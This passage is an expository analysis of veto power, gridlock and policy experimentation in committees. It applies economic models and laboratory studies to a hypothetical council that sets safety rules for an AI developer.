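As members become very patient, they may stop agreeing altogether. In one numerical example in the 2010 draft, members whose preferences agree 64% of the time never vote for the same rule in that limit.

More surprisingly, the 2016 article claims that complete gridlock can occur between members with "arbitrarily similar preferences" if they are patient enough. The threshold formula helps to explain this. If two members never agree, *P* is 1 and *m* is a member's average preference over all conditions, so her threshold is −*mδ*/(1 − *δ*). As *δ* approaches 1, its size grows without limit for any nonzero *m*, however small. Two members, one with an average just above zero and the other just below, can therefore have thresholds so extreme that they never agree.

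Suppose the averages are 0.01 and −0.01 and *δ* is 0.999. The members want different rules less than 1% of the time. But if each expects the other never to give way, their thresholds are about −10 and 10, and both expectations are correct. The Developer refuses the strict rule in nearly every emergency because it believes the Trustee would never agree to drop it, and the Trustee refuses to give the rule up because she believes she would never get it back.

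These same two members also have a much better equilibrium. If each expects the other to vote according to present conditions, their thresholds are close to zero and they vote together more than 99% of the time. The 2011 draft shows that when one member always leans stricter than the other and there are several equilibria of this kind, both members are better off in the one with the smallest thresholds. So for near-identical members, gridlock depends on what they expect of each other, and it seems reasonable to hope that a small committee would reach the better equilibrium. The members in the table's last row are far enough apart, and patient enough, that their only equilibrium is one in which they almost never agree.

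For any given gap between the members' views, complete gridlock is possible if they are patient enough. But for a given level of patience, members whose average views are close enough avoid it, at least when one of them always leans stricter than the other. The result suggests that similar views don't guarantee agreement, but it doesn't mean that similar members usually fail to agree.

### More consensus, more partisanship

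The same reasoning applies to bigger committees. If the members can be ranked from laxest to strictest, and conditions never change that order, the outcome depends on the two pivots. In the council, these are the Developer and the Trustee. Under simple majority voting, the Expert is both pivots. Nobody can lock the Expert into anything, so the Expert can safely vote on present conditions alone. With open proposals, the council would then go to 7 after the incident and back to 4 when calm returned.

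Requiring a larger majority slows change because more members have to agree. The members whose votes are pivotal also want more different policies, so each has more reason to protect the status quo she prefers. Dziuda and Loeper (2018), in *Dynamic Pivotal Politics*, apply this to lawmaking with a dynamic version of the kind of model Krehbiel used for Congress. They find that members vote in a more polarized way when the institution requires more consensus, when the policy environment is more volatile, and when they expect future policy makers to be further apart. They conclude that earlier research underestimated how much checks and balances slow change.

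*Voting Rules in a Changing Environment* (Loeper and Dziuda, 2014), an earlier version of that work, gives another explanation. When a rule change needs more than a simple majority, the deciding vote depends on which rule is in place. The Trustee has the deciding vote when the rule is strict, because the council needs her consent to loosen it, and the Developer has it when the rule is lax. Each member therefore prefers the rule that will give her the deciding vote next time, apart from what she thinks of the rule itself.

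The council's *w* rises with volatility. If everyone expects an emergency to last for years, *w* is small and the Developer votes mostly on present conditions. If conditions swing back and forth quickly, *w* is larger, because any change is likely to outlast the conditions that justified it. Volatility therefore makes members less willing to change the rules, even though that is when a committee most needs to revise them.

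### Do real committees vote like this?

Central banks are a natural place to look for evidence, because a committee sets an interest rate that stays in place until the committee changes it, and the members meet often while the economy changes around them. *The Dynamic (In)efficiency of Monetary Policy by Committee* (Riboni and Ruge-Murcia, 2005) starts from the observation that central banks change their interest rates infrequently. In its model, members with different preferences worry about future votes and so tend to stick to the last rate they agreed on. A fear of being locked in could therefore explain why rates change so rarely, but so could many other things.

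Riboni and Ruge-Murcia later compared four theories of how these committees decide (*Monetary Policy by Committee*, 2010). In the first, a change needs a supermajority. In the second, the chairman controls which proposal goes to a vote. In the third, the chairman decides alone, and in the fourth, the median member decides. They fitted all four theories to the interest rate decisions of five central banks, and the supermajority theory fitted best for all five.

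This result is surprising because central bank committees don't generally have a formal supermajority rule. A study by the Brussels think tank Bruegel helps explain it. The study covered more than 20 years of decisions at the Bank of England, the US Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank, and all three seemed to value unanimity, although their committees were formally of different types. If members feel they should all agree, several of them have something like a veto in practice, whatever the written voting rule. A company board that values consensus might likewise have more veto holders than its charter lists.

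Riboni and Ruge-Murcia later called the supermajority assumption ad hoc, and tried to explain where the apparent need for consensus comes from. In *The Power of the Federal Reserve Chair* (2020), they studied decisions made between October 1974 and December 2008 by the committee that sets US interest rates. A majority always adopted the chair's proposal. Members dissented in about a third of the meetings, but with few dissenting votes each time. Riboni and Ruge-Murcia argue that proposals passed because chairs propose what they know will pass, not because they dictate policy.

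In the bargaining model, the chair proposes an interest rate, and if the committee rejects it, the median member may get to make a counter-proposal. If the talks break down, the previous meeting's rate continues. In the alternative model, the chair gets exactly the rate he or she wants, except that the committee ignores differences of up to a quarter of a percentage point. The bargaining model, with a moderate chance of a counter-proposal, fitted the data better for the whole period and for each of the five chairs separately. This is evidence that the existing rate influences what committees agree to. But because members in the model judge a proposed rate only by how well it suits them at that meeting, the result is not evidence for or against the idea that members fear future vetoes.

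A change in Israeli law comes closer to an experiment. Until the Bank of Israel Law of 2010, the bank's governor set interest rates alone; afterwards, a committee voted on them. Ruge-Murcia and Riboni (2017), in *Collective versus individual Decision-Making*, compared the two periods and found a larger bias towards the status quo under the committee. This fits the theory, since a single decision-maker can always reverse a decision without facing anyone else's veto. However, the comparison covers only one bank, and the world economy was also changing in those years. Even a committee whose members never thought ahead would change rates less often than one person, because more people have to agree.

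According to the gridlock theories described earlier, a legislature passes more laws when more existing policies lie outside the gridlock interval. Researchers who study Congress have trouble measuring where existing policies are, so many assumed that these were spread evenly along the scale, in the same way every year. Woon and Cook (2015), in *Competing Gridlock Models and Status Quo Policies*, point out that this assumption contradicts the theories being tested. In those theories, each round of lawmaking moves policies into the interval, so where policies are today depends on earlier rounds.

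For the council, assuming that existing rules are spread evenly can be badly misleading. If nobody looks ahead and the Trustee proposes, the first incident leaves the rule at 6 even after calm returns. After a second, identical incident, the gridlock interval is again 5 to 9, so the rule is already inside it and nothing changes. If existing rules were spread evenly from 0 to 10, there would be a 60% chance of finding one outside the interval after any such incident. An observer might conclude that the members no longer took incidents seriously, although their preferences were the same both times.

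Woon and Cook estimated models in which each year's starting point depends on earlier lawmaking. They compared a model with only pivotal legislators against several that added different kinds of party influence. Both pivotal legislators and parties mattered for how much Congress passes, but parties mattered less than earlier work had suggested. Parties seemed to control the agenda only on the most prominent legislation. This supports including a committee's history in any test of gridlock, but Woon and Cook did not test whether legislators refuse changes they currently want.

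It is hard to test whether members refuse a change because they fear being locked into it, since nobody can observe their reasons directly. Chicago Policy Review's *How Fear of the Future Causes Political Gridlock* (2017), a summary of Dziuda and Loeper's work, notes that voting records may not reflect what legislators believe. A Developer that votes against a stricter rule after an incident may think the incident was unimportant, or it may be alarmed but expect to be stuck with the rule. A better test would compare how the same members vote on permanent and temporary versions of the same change. If they accept the temporary version much more often, fear of lock-in is a likely reason. For now, there is fairly good evidence that committees are slow to change, but the evidence that this fear is the cause is mostly indirect.

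### How an AI committee might differ

Some of the model's assumptions may not hold for the bodies that govern AI companies. For example, it assumes that the same two interests will face each other at every future vote, but boards can change quickly, as OpenAI's did in November 2023. Suppose the Developer expects to write the next proposal and expects a new Trustee who will want only 3 in calm conditions. The Developer can then replace any rule between 4 and 6 with 2, because the new Trustee likes 2 at least as much as any of them. Since the future rule will be 2 whatever the council does now, the Developer loses nothing later by accepting 6 during the emergency.

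Turnover could also make members more likely to refuse a change. A Developer that trusts the present Trustee to loosen the rule later may still refuse to tighten it now if it thinks her successor will be stricter. Members who are about to leave, however, might care less about the next vote and so be more willing to change the rule now. This depends on whether they care what happens to the rule after they leave.

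Another assumption is that conditions fluctuate around a stable average. The business cycle roughly does this, but AI systems have been getting steadily more capable, and the risks may be rising with them. If the Developer expects to want 5 next year as well, it accepts 6 whatever its *w*. A smaller lasting rise in its preferred level doesn't help. A Developer that expects to want 4 next year is just as reluctant to tighten as one that expects to want 2, because each step above 4 still moves the rule a step further from what it will want then. So the members need to agree that most of the present alarm is permanently justified, and they often disagree about this after an incident.

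Dziuda and Loeper also assume that today's rule has no effect on what members will want later. A developer that has built the tests a strict rule requires may find that they are cheap to keep, and then its preferred level wouldn't fall all the way back to 2. If it foresees this, it has less reason to refuse. But it might also foresee that the Trustee will get used to the stricter rule and want an even stricter one, which would give it more reason to refuse.

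The model also leaves out promises, since its members vote only on current conditions and never reward or punish each other for past votes. Dziuda and Loeper defend this assumption for legislatures, where members come and go and may not remember old bargains. Five people who meet every month for years can more easily remember and enforce a bargain. The Trustee could promise to loosen the rule when calm returns, and she would have a reason to keep her word, because otherwise the Developer would refuse to tighten it in the next emergency. This works best if emergencies are frequent. If they happen once in ten years, she may be tempted to keep the strict rule because the next emergency is probably far off.

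A committee with a release veto can sometimes avoid the problem. If the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee holds back one model after an incident, the company's leaders don't have to worry about inheriting a stricter rule. They may accept a delay of a few weeks much more readily than a permanent rule that would have caused the same delay.

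## What difference does it make if only some members hold a veto?

In the last section, the Developer and the Trustee each hesitated to change a rule because the other could veto changing it back. If the Trustee lost her veto, the Developer could agree to a strict emergency rule more easily, because she could no longer block its repeal on her own. But she would have much less say over the rule that came afterwards.

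The *Shapley-Shubik index* measures how unequally a set of voting rules divides power among members. If members join a proposal's supporters one at a time, the pivotal member is the one whose vote gives the proposal enough support to pass. A member's index is the share of all possible joining orders in which that member is pivotal.

Five members can join in 120 different orders. When the Developer and the Trustee both have vetoes, the Investor is pivotal only if it joins third, after both of them. That happens in 4 of the 120 orders, or 3.3%. The Expert and the Regulator also have 3.3% each, and the two veto holders have 45% each. If only the Developer has a veto, the Investor is pivotal when it joins third and the Developer is one of the two before it, which happens in 10% of the orders. The Expert, the Regulator and the Trustee also have 10% each, and the Developer has the remaining 60%.

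The index measures how unequally power is divided among members, not how hard rules are to change. Each member has 20% of the power if nobody has a veto, and also if all five do, because then the last to join is always pivotal. But in calm conditions, the council without vetoes can replace any rule except 4, while the council with five vetoes can't replace any rule from 2 to 6.

The calculation also treats every joining order as equally likely, regardless of what the members want. When the rule is 4 and conditions are calm, the Developer and the Trustee never support the same change, so their combined 90% does not help them change the rule. The index also does not account for who makes the proposals, although after the incident the proposer determined whether the rule became 5 or 6.

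### One veto and one incident

Suppose the Trustee has no veto and the members vote without looking ahead. A change still needs three votes, including the Developer's. The incident raises the rule from 4 to 6, as before, as long as someone other than the Developer proposes the change. When calm returns, the Developer proposes 2. The Investor wants 3, so it prefers 2 to 6 and votes yes. The Expert wants 4 and finds 2 and 6 equally bad, so it votes yes too. The proposal passes, leaving the rule two points below where it stood before the incident.

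The Developer could not have done this without the incident. At 4, the rule was what the Expert wanted, and the Regulator and the Trustee wanted a stricter one. Once the rule had become stricter than the Expert wanted, the Developer could replace it with one that was more lenient than the Expert wanted. If the emergency rule is *r*, between 4 and 6, the Expert will later accept anything down to 8 − *r*. An emergency rule of 5 would therefore have fallen only to 3.

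Someone else may propose first when calm returns. If each member is equally likely to make the proposal at every calm vote, the rule will eventually settle at 2, 3 or 4, with a two-in-three chance of ending up below 4. It can't settle above 4, because the Developer, the Investor and the Expert all prefer 4 to anything higher. With the Trustee's veto in place, the emergency rule of 6 would have lasted.

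A Developer that looks ahead no longer has a reason to resist the emergency rule, because it can vote for 6 during the emergency and expect to get 2 afterwards. Taking away the Trustee's veto therefore makes the council quicker to act after an incident, but it may also make the rule laxer in calm times.

### Repeated bargaining with one veto holder

*Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power* (Nunnari, 2021) models how much a single veto holder can get when voting continues indefinitely. Three members divide a fixed sum in every period, and each cares only about their own share. One member, chosen at random, proposes a division. It passes if the veto holder and at least one other member vote yes. Otherwise, the previous period's division applies again. As in Dziuda and Loeper's model, a higher *δ* means more patient members.

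Suppose the Developer holds the veto and shares 100 units with the Investor and the Expert. The Developer has 40, the Investor 50 and the Expert 10. If nobody looks ahead, the Developer's first proposal seeks the Expert's vote, because the Expert will settle for 10 and the Investor would want 50. The Expert keeps 10, the Investor gets nothing and the Developer takes 90. The next time the Developer proposes, the Investor has nothing to lose and accepts a share of zero, so the Developer takes all 100.

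Members who look ahead demand more for their support. Suppose the Developer has 40 units, the Investor 60 and the Expert none. The Expert has a one in three chance of proposing next, and could then take the Investor's 60 units if the Developer consents. Nobody can later take any units that the Developer gains now, because it will never accept a smaller share. The Expert therefore wants something in return for helping the Developer gain them.

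A short calculation gives the size of this payment. Let *R* be the value of one unit to the ordinary member who holds it, counting later periods. Let *p* be the value to the Expert, just before the next draw, of each unit that the Investor holds. If the Expert proposes, she takes those units, which are then worth *R* each to her. If the Investor proposes, nothing changes and she waits for another draw, which is worth *δp*. If the Developer proposes, it offers her just enough to make her indifferent to waiting, so this is also worth *δp*. Each case has a probability of one third, so

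*p* = (*R* + 2*δp*)/3, which means that *R* = (3 − 2*δ*)*p*.

If the Investor holds *s* units, the Expert accepts an offer of *d* units when *dR* is at least *δps*. The smallest offer she accepts is therefore

*d* = *s* × *δ*/(3 − 2*δ*).

This is always less than *s*, so the Developer gains every time it proposes. The table shows the formula's results for the starting division of 40, 60 and 0.

| Patience (*δ*) | Developer's share after its first proposal | Its proposals needed to pass 95 |
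|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 85 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 70 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 55 | 9 |

The Developer makes a third of all proposals, so it takes about 27 periods on average to make nine. Patience slows the Developer greatly, but its share still gets arbitrarily close to 100.

The initial division affects how the committee reaches the final one. When both ordinary members have something, the Developer may accept a cut. With *δ* at 0.75 and an initial division of 40 for the Developer, 50 for the Investor and 10 for the Expert, the Developer will agree to a proposal that gives it 35, the Investor 65 and the Expert nothing, because it can then win the Expert's vote with a smaller share when its own turn to propose comes. An earlier version of the paper, Nunnari (2018), *Dynamic Legislative Bargaining with Veto Power*, compares this with a committee that decides only once. In that committee, the initial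 division strongly affects the outcome, and the veto holder never supports a cut in its own share.

When *δ* is below 0.6, the only division that can last gives the veto holder everything. But when the members are more patient, with *δ* above about 0.68, Nunnari also finds equilibria in which a division that gives something to all three can last. *Endogenous limits on veto power in dynamic bargaining* reaches a more hopeful conclusion from a similar model. In its equilibrium, the ordinary members protect each other if they are patient and start with large shares, presumably because each sees that she would lose next. So a veto holder's long-run power depends partly on whether the other members expect each other to resist.

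A veto holder can gain less when a committee sets a safety rule on a single scale than when it divides a sum of money. The Developer can't win the Expert's vote by offering it something taken from the Regulator, so the Developer's gains in the council stop somewhere between 4 and 2. A framework with many parts is closer to Nunnari's model. The Developer could keep the biological tests that the Expert cares about and drop the incident reports that only the Regulator wanted, then try to remove the tests at a later review.

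### Who else can propose, and who else can block

Nunnari also varies how often the veto holder proposes. A veto holder that proposes more often gains faster, partly because it has more chances and partly because other members ask for less when they expect to propose rarely. If it makes every proposal, it needs at most two to take everything. Any chance of proposing, however small, is enough for it to eventually take nearly everything in the class of equilibria that Nunnari considers most reasonable, where small changes in the status quo have small effects and proposers choose consistently.

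If the veto holder can never propose, however, it keeps exactly the share it had in the initial division, and the other two members compete for the rest. For a company's safety rules, it therefore matters whether the executives who can block a revision also write the drafts. Executives who do both are in the position of Nunnari's veto holder, while those who can only block can defend what the first version gave them but can't add to it.

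Nunnari's model has a single veto holder, but we can work out what would happen with more. If all three members have a veto, each can block any loss. Since the sum is fixed, nobody can gain either, so the initial division lasts forever. If only two have a veto, they can't take from each other, but they don't need the third member's vote, so they can take everything that member has. A second veto therefore protects the member who gets it but can make things worse for those who still have none, just as a veto for the Trustee cuts the Investor's index from 10% to 3.3%.

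### Veto holders in the laboratory

Nunnari tested the theory on 96 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, in committees of three with one veto holder each. Each committee divided 60 units, worth $2, in every round. The computer chose the first division at random. Every member then wrote a proposal, and the computer picked one for a vote. After each round, a die roll decided whether the game continued. The chance of another round was one half in some sessions and three quarters in others, with the higher chance representing more patient members.

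Most of the results fit the theory. A veto holder who had at least two thirds of the sum still had at least that much after the next vote in 97% or 98% of cases. Veto holders' average share rose from round to round, but more slowly in the patient committees. When veto holders made proposals, they asked for about 13 units more than they already had if the committee was impatient, and about 8 more if it was patient.

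The subjects abandoned equal divisions more slowly than the theory predicts. According to the theory, when each member has a substantial share, the next proposal should take away one ordinary member's share. But divisions that gave everyone at least a quarter survived the next vote 80% of the time in patient committees and 55% of the time in impatient ones. Divisions that mostly benefited the two ordinary members survived 67% and 29% of the time, respectively. A liking for fairness could explain why such divisions lasted, but it doesn't easily explain why patience made them last so much longer. Mutual protection among the ordinary members would explain both.

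Veto holders gained even when ordinary members made the proposal. When their proposals passed, the veto holder's share rose by about 4 units in patient committees and 7 in impatient ones, although in theory ordinary members never have to offer the veto holder more than it already has.

Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010), in *Veto power in committees*, studied committees that divide a sum of money only once. Members without a veto were much more willing to compromise than members with one. *Dissertation abstract*, the summary of a thesis on veto bargaining, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. Each failed vote shrank the sum, by 50% in "urgent" committees and by 5% in the others. Committees with a veto holder took longer to agree than those without one, so they lost more of the money.

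The theory behind that experiment predicts a worse outcome for ordinary members than the experiment found. In Winter (1994), *Voting And Vetoing*, ordinary members earn nothing in any equilibrium, because the veto holder can make them compete against each other. Winter considers deadlines and extra ordinary members as ways to reduce the veto holder's power, while the thesis, like Nunnari, points to limits on the veto holder's right to propose.

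In Nunnari's experiment, the old division continues after a failed vote, so a veto holder with a large share loses nothing by refusing. In the other experiment, refusing costs the veto holder money too, but veto holders still conceded less than the other members did. A veto probably strengthens its holder's bargaining position in both situations, though the participants were students dividing a few dollars, with no company to run or reputation for safety to protect.

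### When the agenda matters more than votes

A person who controls the proposals may not need a vote. In the model in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022), one person makes every proposal but can't vote. In each of a fixed number of rounds, the voters choose by simple majority between her proposal and the current default, and the winner becomes the default for the next round. Only the final winner takes effect. The voters foresee what she will do, and she can't commit to anything in advance.

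An example has four possible policies, *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*. The proposer likes *w* best, then *x*, then *y*, and *z* least. The initial default is *z*, and the three voters have these preferences:

| Voter | From best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | *z*, *w*, *x*, *y* |
| 2 | *x*, *y*, *z*, *w* |
| 3 | *y*, *z*, *w*, *x* |

All three voters prefer *z* to *w*, but with three rounds the proposer still gets *w*, by proposing *y*, then *x*, then *w*. In the first round, the voters know that accepting *y* will eventually lead to *w*. They also know that refusing keeps the default, *z*, only for that round, because she can use the two remaining rounds to get them to *x*. Voters 1 and 3 prefer *w* to *x*, so they accept *y*.

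Ali and colleagues prove that, given enough rounds, the proposer always gets her favourite policy if every other policy has an alternative that both she and a majority prefer. This condition usually fails when policies lie on a single scale. She can't improve on any policy between her own favourite and the median voter's, because a majority will refuse to move further from the median. But with three or more issues, the condition almost always holds. A proposer can therefore gain from bundling issues, even if one is already settled the way she likes. A manager who drafts one large revision covering tests, security and reporting may get more of what she wants than if she had to put each to a separate vote.

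Her power also depends on a deadline. In the example, she gets only *y* if there is a single round. She also gets only *y* if the number of rounds is unlimited, because the voters know that she would never stop at *x* and so refuse to move there. A committee that can reopen its rules at any time is closer to the unlimited case, while a review with a fixed end date gives the person drafting it more power.

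A veto holder can refuse every proposal and keep the initial default, so she never ends up with a policy she likes less. In the example, giving any one of the three voters a veto rules out *w*. The outcome is *z* if voter 1 holds the veto, *x* if voter 2 does, and *y* if voter 3 does. The other voters have no such protection. When voter 2 holds the veto, voters 1 and 3 both get *x*, which they like less than the initial default.

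Members can also vote on who has the power to block and propose. *The Politics of Collective Principals* (Anesi and Buisseret, 2022) models a group that makes repeated offers to an outsider without knowing how little the outsider would accept. The members can change their procedure before each offer. If they care enough about the short run, control always ends up with one member. Members who want a quick agreement may need the vote of a colleague who will support a generous offer only if she can decide all later ones, so they give her that power. A majority rule with a veto can have the same effect as a formal dictatorship if the proposals come in the right order.

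### Vetoes that work in one direction

A one-way veto over the text of a rule lets its holder block either tightening or loosening the rule, but not both. The OpenAI committee's one-way veto is different because it applies to releases. The next table shows which rules the council could not replace in calm conditions under different vetoes. Every change needs three votes.

| Who can block | Rules that nobody can replace |
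|---|---|
| No single member | 4 |
| Developer, any change | 2 to 4 |
| Developer, tightening only | 2 to 4 |
| Trustee, any change | 4 to 6 |
| Trustee, loosening only | 4 to 6 |
| Developer and Trustee, any change | 2 to 6 |

A veto over loosening protects the Trustee as well as a full veto would. A stricter rule needs the Expert's vote, and whenever the Expert likes a stricter rule at least as much as the current one, so does the Trustee. She would therefore never veto a stricter rule that the Expert supports. Likewise, the Developer loses nothing if it can block only tightening.

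A full veto and a veto only on loosening have different effects once somebody else becomes Trustee. Suppose the new Trustee wants a level of 2 in calm conditions, as the Developer does. With a full veto, she can block every attempt to tighten a rule of 2 or more, and the committee cannot replace any rule between 2 and 3, inclusive. If she can block only loosening, the veto does no harm. The Expert, the Regulator and the Investor can raise a rule of 2 without her, and the only rule the committee cannot replace is 3, the Investor's preferred level and now the median. Limiting a safety veto to one direction therefore protects against a change of holder and gives up little.

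Over repeated incidents, a one-way veto determines whether the rule settles above or below the Expert's preferred level. Once calm returns and voting ends, a rule that started at 4 will be at 4 or below if the Developer can block tightening, and at 4 or above if the Trustee can block loosening. With the Trustee's veto, the rule may go as high as 9 during an emergency, but she will want it lower afterwards unless she stays as alarmed as she was. If she still wants 9, the rule can stay there even though nobody else wants more than 5.

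Rules can also become too lax without anyone changing them. Suppose every member's preferred level rises by 1 each year as AI systems grow more capable. If the Developer can block tightening, a rule of 4 stays in force until the third year, when the Developer itself wants 5. If the Trustee can block loosening and nobody can block tightening, the Expert, the Regulator and the Trustee can raise the rule in the first year. When risks are growing, a member with a veto over tightening can therefore make the rule laxer relative to those risks without proposing any change.

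## How does a committee vote while it is still learning how large the risk is?

So far, the council's members have known how strict a rule they wanted in present conditions. In practice they are often unsure how dangerous a system is, and they learn partly from what happens when people use it. The rule in force therefore affects how much evidence they have at the next vote.

Suppose the council may loosen its rule to let a developer offer a new system to everyone. First, the developer releases it to a few thousand customers. The members think there is a 60% chance that the system is safe. A safe system never causes a serious incident, while an unsafe one causes incidents at random, at an average rate of *λ* per quarter. After *t* quarters without an incident, the probability that the system is safe is

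*p*(*t*) = *p*₀ / (*p*₀ + (1 − *p*₀)e^(−*λt*)).

Here *p*₀ is the starting belief of 0.6, and e^(−*λt*) is the chance that an unsafe system would get through *t* quarters without an incident. If *λ* is 0.5, that chance is 61% for a single quarter, so one incident-free quarter is weak evidence and raises the members' confidence only from 60% to 71%.

Members also differ in how confident they must be before they will vote for the looser rule.

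| Member | Confidence needed | Quarters without an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (veto) | 70% | 0.9 |
| Investor | 75% | 1.4 |
| Expert | 80% | 2.0 |
| Regulator | 90% | 3.6 |
| Safety Trustee (veto) | 95% | 5.1 |

If nobody had a veto, the council would loosen the rule after two quarters, when the Expert became the third member in favour. With both vetoes, it has to wait 5.1 quarters for the Trustee. The Developer's veto doesn't change the date, because the Developer is convinced first. There is a 37% chance that an incident will end the trial before the Trustee is satisfied.

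A smaller trial takes longer to persuade the Trustee. If half as many customers means half as many incidents, *λ* falls to 0.25 and she needs 10.2 quarters. If the rule forbids any trial and no evidence comes from elsewhere, the members' confidence stays at 60% and she never consents, so a strict rule can stay in force indefinitely even if the system is safe.

### Trying a policy without knowing who will gain

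In *Learning While Voting*, Strulovici (2010) models a group that repeatedly chooses between a safe policy, which gives everyone a known benefit, and a risky one, which is good for some members and bad for others. Members can't learn whether the risky policy benefits them unless it is in force. A person deciding alone would try a risky policy even if it looked slightly worse than the safe one, because she could keep it if it suited her and drop it otherwise.

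The other members of a group may drop a risky policy after one member learns that she gains from it, which Strulovici calls winner frustration, or keep it after she learns that she loses from it, which he calls the loser trap. Both possibilities make experimenting less attractive, so in his main model a group voting by simple majority gives up on risky policies too early.

An example shows how strong this effect can be, though its numbers are not Strulovici's. Suppose the five council members have no vetoes and the current rule is worth 3 to each of them. A looser rule would be worth 4 to each member who gains from it and 0 to each who loses. Each member has an even chance of gaining, independently of the others. Trying the looser rule would do no harm and would immediately show who gains and who loses. The members would then vote on whether to keep it.

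| Votes needed to keep the looser rule | Chance that a member gains but the council drops the rule | Chance that a member loses but the council keeps it | Average value of trying it, per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 16% | −0.125 |
| 4 | 34% | 3% | +0.063 |
| 5 | 47% | 0% | +0.031 |

A member who could decide alone would always try the looser rule, which would be worth 0.5 to her on average. Under simple majority, all five would refuse even this free and instant trial. Unanimity removes the loser trap, so they accept the trial, but they keep the looser rule only if all five turn out to gain. Requiring four votes works best here. In a 2009 draft of the article, Strulovici proves that no fixed number of votes is best in every case.

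The draft also describes a voting rule that does achieve the best total outcome. Under this rule, the number of votes needed to continue the policy rises over time on a fixed schedule. If the policy is good, more members should discover as time passes that they gain from it. But the group has to commit to the schedule at the start. If it instead chooses the next threshold at each meeting, whoever is in control can set it to suit themselves, and the result can again be inefficient.

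In Strulovici's main model, good news arrives occasionally, and members grow more pessimistic when none comes. AI trials are usually closer to a variant in his draft, where the only news is of catastrophes and members are reassured when none occur. In that variant, a group may be too reluctant to start a trial, because each member fears being harmed and then outvoted. Once the trial has started, the group may continue it for too long, because members who have not been harmed ignore the losses of those who have.

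Strulovici finds that both fears weaken when members would gain and lose together, so how much they matter for AI depends on how closely the members' interests align. If an incident would hurt all council members about equally, none needs to worry that the others will carry on regardless. But a release could easily divide them if it brings revenue to the Developer and more fraud to the public the Regulator represents.

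A veto over changes also protects the Trustee less than unanimity protects members in the example. Under unanimity, the looser rule ends as soon as one member objects, but her veto can't end one that is already in force.

### Agreeing to start and agreeing to stop

Anesi and Bowen (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in Committees*, study how a committee can fail both to start a trial and to stop one. Members inherit a status quo and choose between a risky reform and a safe alternative. They know how much each of them would gain if the reform worked, but not whether it works. Each failure makes all of them less confident that it works, and a single success proves that it does.

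Members disagree about when to stop a trial because those who would gain more from its success, relative to the safe alternative, want to continue longer. In a 2018 working paper, Anesi and Bowen show that if members can't compensate each other, the less enthusiastic of two pivotal members determines whether the trial starts and the more enthusiastic one determines when it stops. The outcome is generally inefficient, because the more enthusiastic member's preferred stopping point is best for the whole committee only by coincidence.

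In one example, a committee of five needs four votes for any change. A success is worth 2 to every member, and the chance that the reform is good is two thirds. The safe alternative gives three members 1 per period and the other two almost nothing. The first three would like to try the reform until their confidence that it is good fell to 60%. The other two would hardly ever want to stop, and together they can block a return to the safe alternative. If the reform continues forever, each of the first three expects only 8/9 per period, less than the 1 she already gets. They therefore refuse to start, although all five would be better off with a short trial.

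The outcome improves if the committee can tax members' benefits and redistribute the proceeds. If it can redistribute everything, every member wants the largest possible total benefit, so the efficient trial takes place under any voting rule. When nobody has a veto, being able to redistribute even a very small share can be enough for this to happen.

This works because the committee can exclude any single member. Suppose four of the five share the transferable money and follow the efficient plan. If one of them votes to prolong a failed trial, the committee can form a new group without her, and she loses her share at later meetings. When meetings are frequent, she would gain much less by breaking the plan at one meeting than she would lose afterwards. However, Anesi and Bowen show only that the committee can cooperate this way, and the same committee also has equilibria in which it doesn't.

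A committee can't pass a plan without a veto holder's consent, so it must compensate her if she would lose from it. Suppose a trial would leave the Trustee 3 units worse off and each of the other four members 2 units better off. The others must then transfer at least 3 of their 8 units of gain, or 37.5%, to win her consent. If they can transfer only 10%, she gets 0.8 units and vetoes the trial. The committee may also have to compensate the Developer to end a trial that has failed. Anesi and Bowen conclude that vetoes are a bigger obstacle to good experiments than limits on redistribution.

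In the model, whether an experiment is good depends only on the members' own payoffs. But a safety trustee may hold a veto because a developer's decisions affect people outside the committee. If a trial would benefit all the other members but endanger the public, her refusal might be the better outcome, even though it would be a failure by the model's measure.

A transfer in an AI body need not be money. A safety-minded veto holder would presumably want something that reduces the risk. In return for a trial, a developer could fund outside testing, give safety researchers more computing power, or accept stricter security rules. Governments bound by the same rule could offer one another chips or technical help. Paying a trustee personally would defeat the purpose of having an independent one.

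The Developer would also have to deliver what it promised. An offer of computing power that safety researchers can use before the trial begins is more credible than a promise to fund them afterwards, when the Developer already has the Trustee's vote. If she thinks the trial could end in catastrophe, the Developer may have nothing to offer that would compensate for the risk.

### What happened in the laboratory

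Freer, Martinelli and Wang (2020), in *Collective experimentation*, tested a simplified version of Strulovici's theory on 96 undergraduates at George Mason University. The students played 15 rounds in groups of three, and the groups changed each round. A safe project paid every member 350 tokens, at 20 tokens to the dollar. A risky project paid each member either 500 or 50 tokens, with an even chance of each. The group first voted on whether to start the risky project, and any member due to receive 500 then had a 50% chance of finding out.

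Half the students then voted on whether to continue. If they continued, those still unsure had another chance of good news before the group voted on whether to adopt the project permanently. Every vote was by simple majority. The other half skipped the middle vote, so a project that started always reached the final vote. In theory, skipping the middle vote is better. When only one of the three members has had good news, the other two will use that vote to abandon the project, because each fears that the other will get good news next and join the first in adopting it.

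In the experiment, only 33% of groups in this situation abandoned the project. Freer and colleagues also report that groups without a middle vote did worse, losing about 14 tokens per round on average compared with taking the safe project, while groups with a middle vote lost about 3. The middle vote still helped in the last five rounds, when groups with it gained about 8 tokens and groups without it lost about 1.

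The students were too optimistic. In the final vote, about a quarter of those who had received no good news still voted for the risky project, although it was then worth only 140 tokens to them on average. When only one member had received good news by the end, groups should have taken the safe project, but those without a middle vote adopted the risky one 36% of the time. Groups with a middle vote did so 22% of the time, because they had already abandoned some of these projects. When at least two members had good news and adoption was the right choice, however, groups with a middle vote adopted the project 75% of the time, compared with 94% for groups without one.

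The results are some evidence for keeping a review in the middle of a trial, even if members may stop it for selfish reasons. They are weaker evidence on whether the fear of being outvoted is real. With these payoffs, a student who had received no good news but whose colleague had could expect about 346 tokens from continuing and 350 from stopping, a difference of around 20 cents. Many people might ignore an incentive that small. The experiment also had no veto holders, and every decision was about the students' own money.

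### When harm cannot be undone

These models mostly assume that a committee can end an experiment and return to the safe policy. Strulovici's draft leaves irreversible decisions to future work and gives greenhouse gas emissions as an example. Some AI releases are also irreversible. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can keep a copy, and a stricter rule won't recover those copies.

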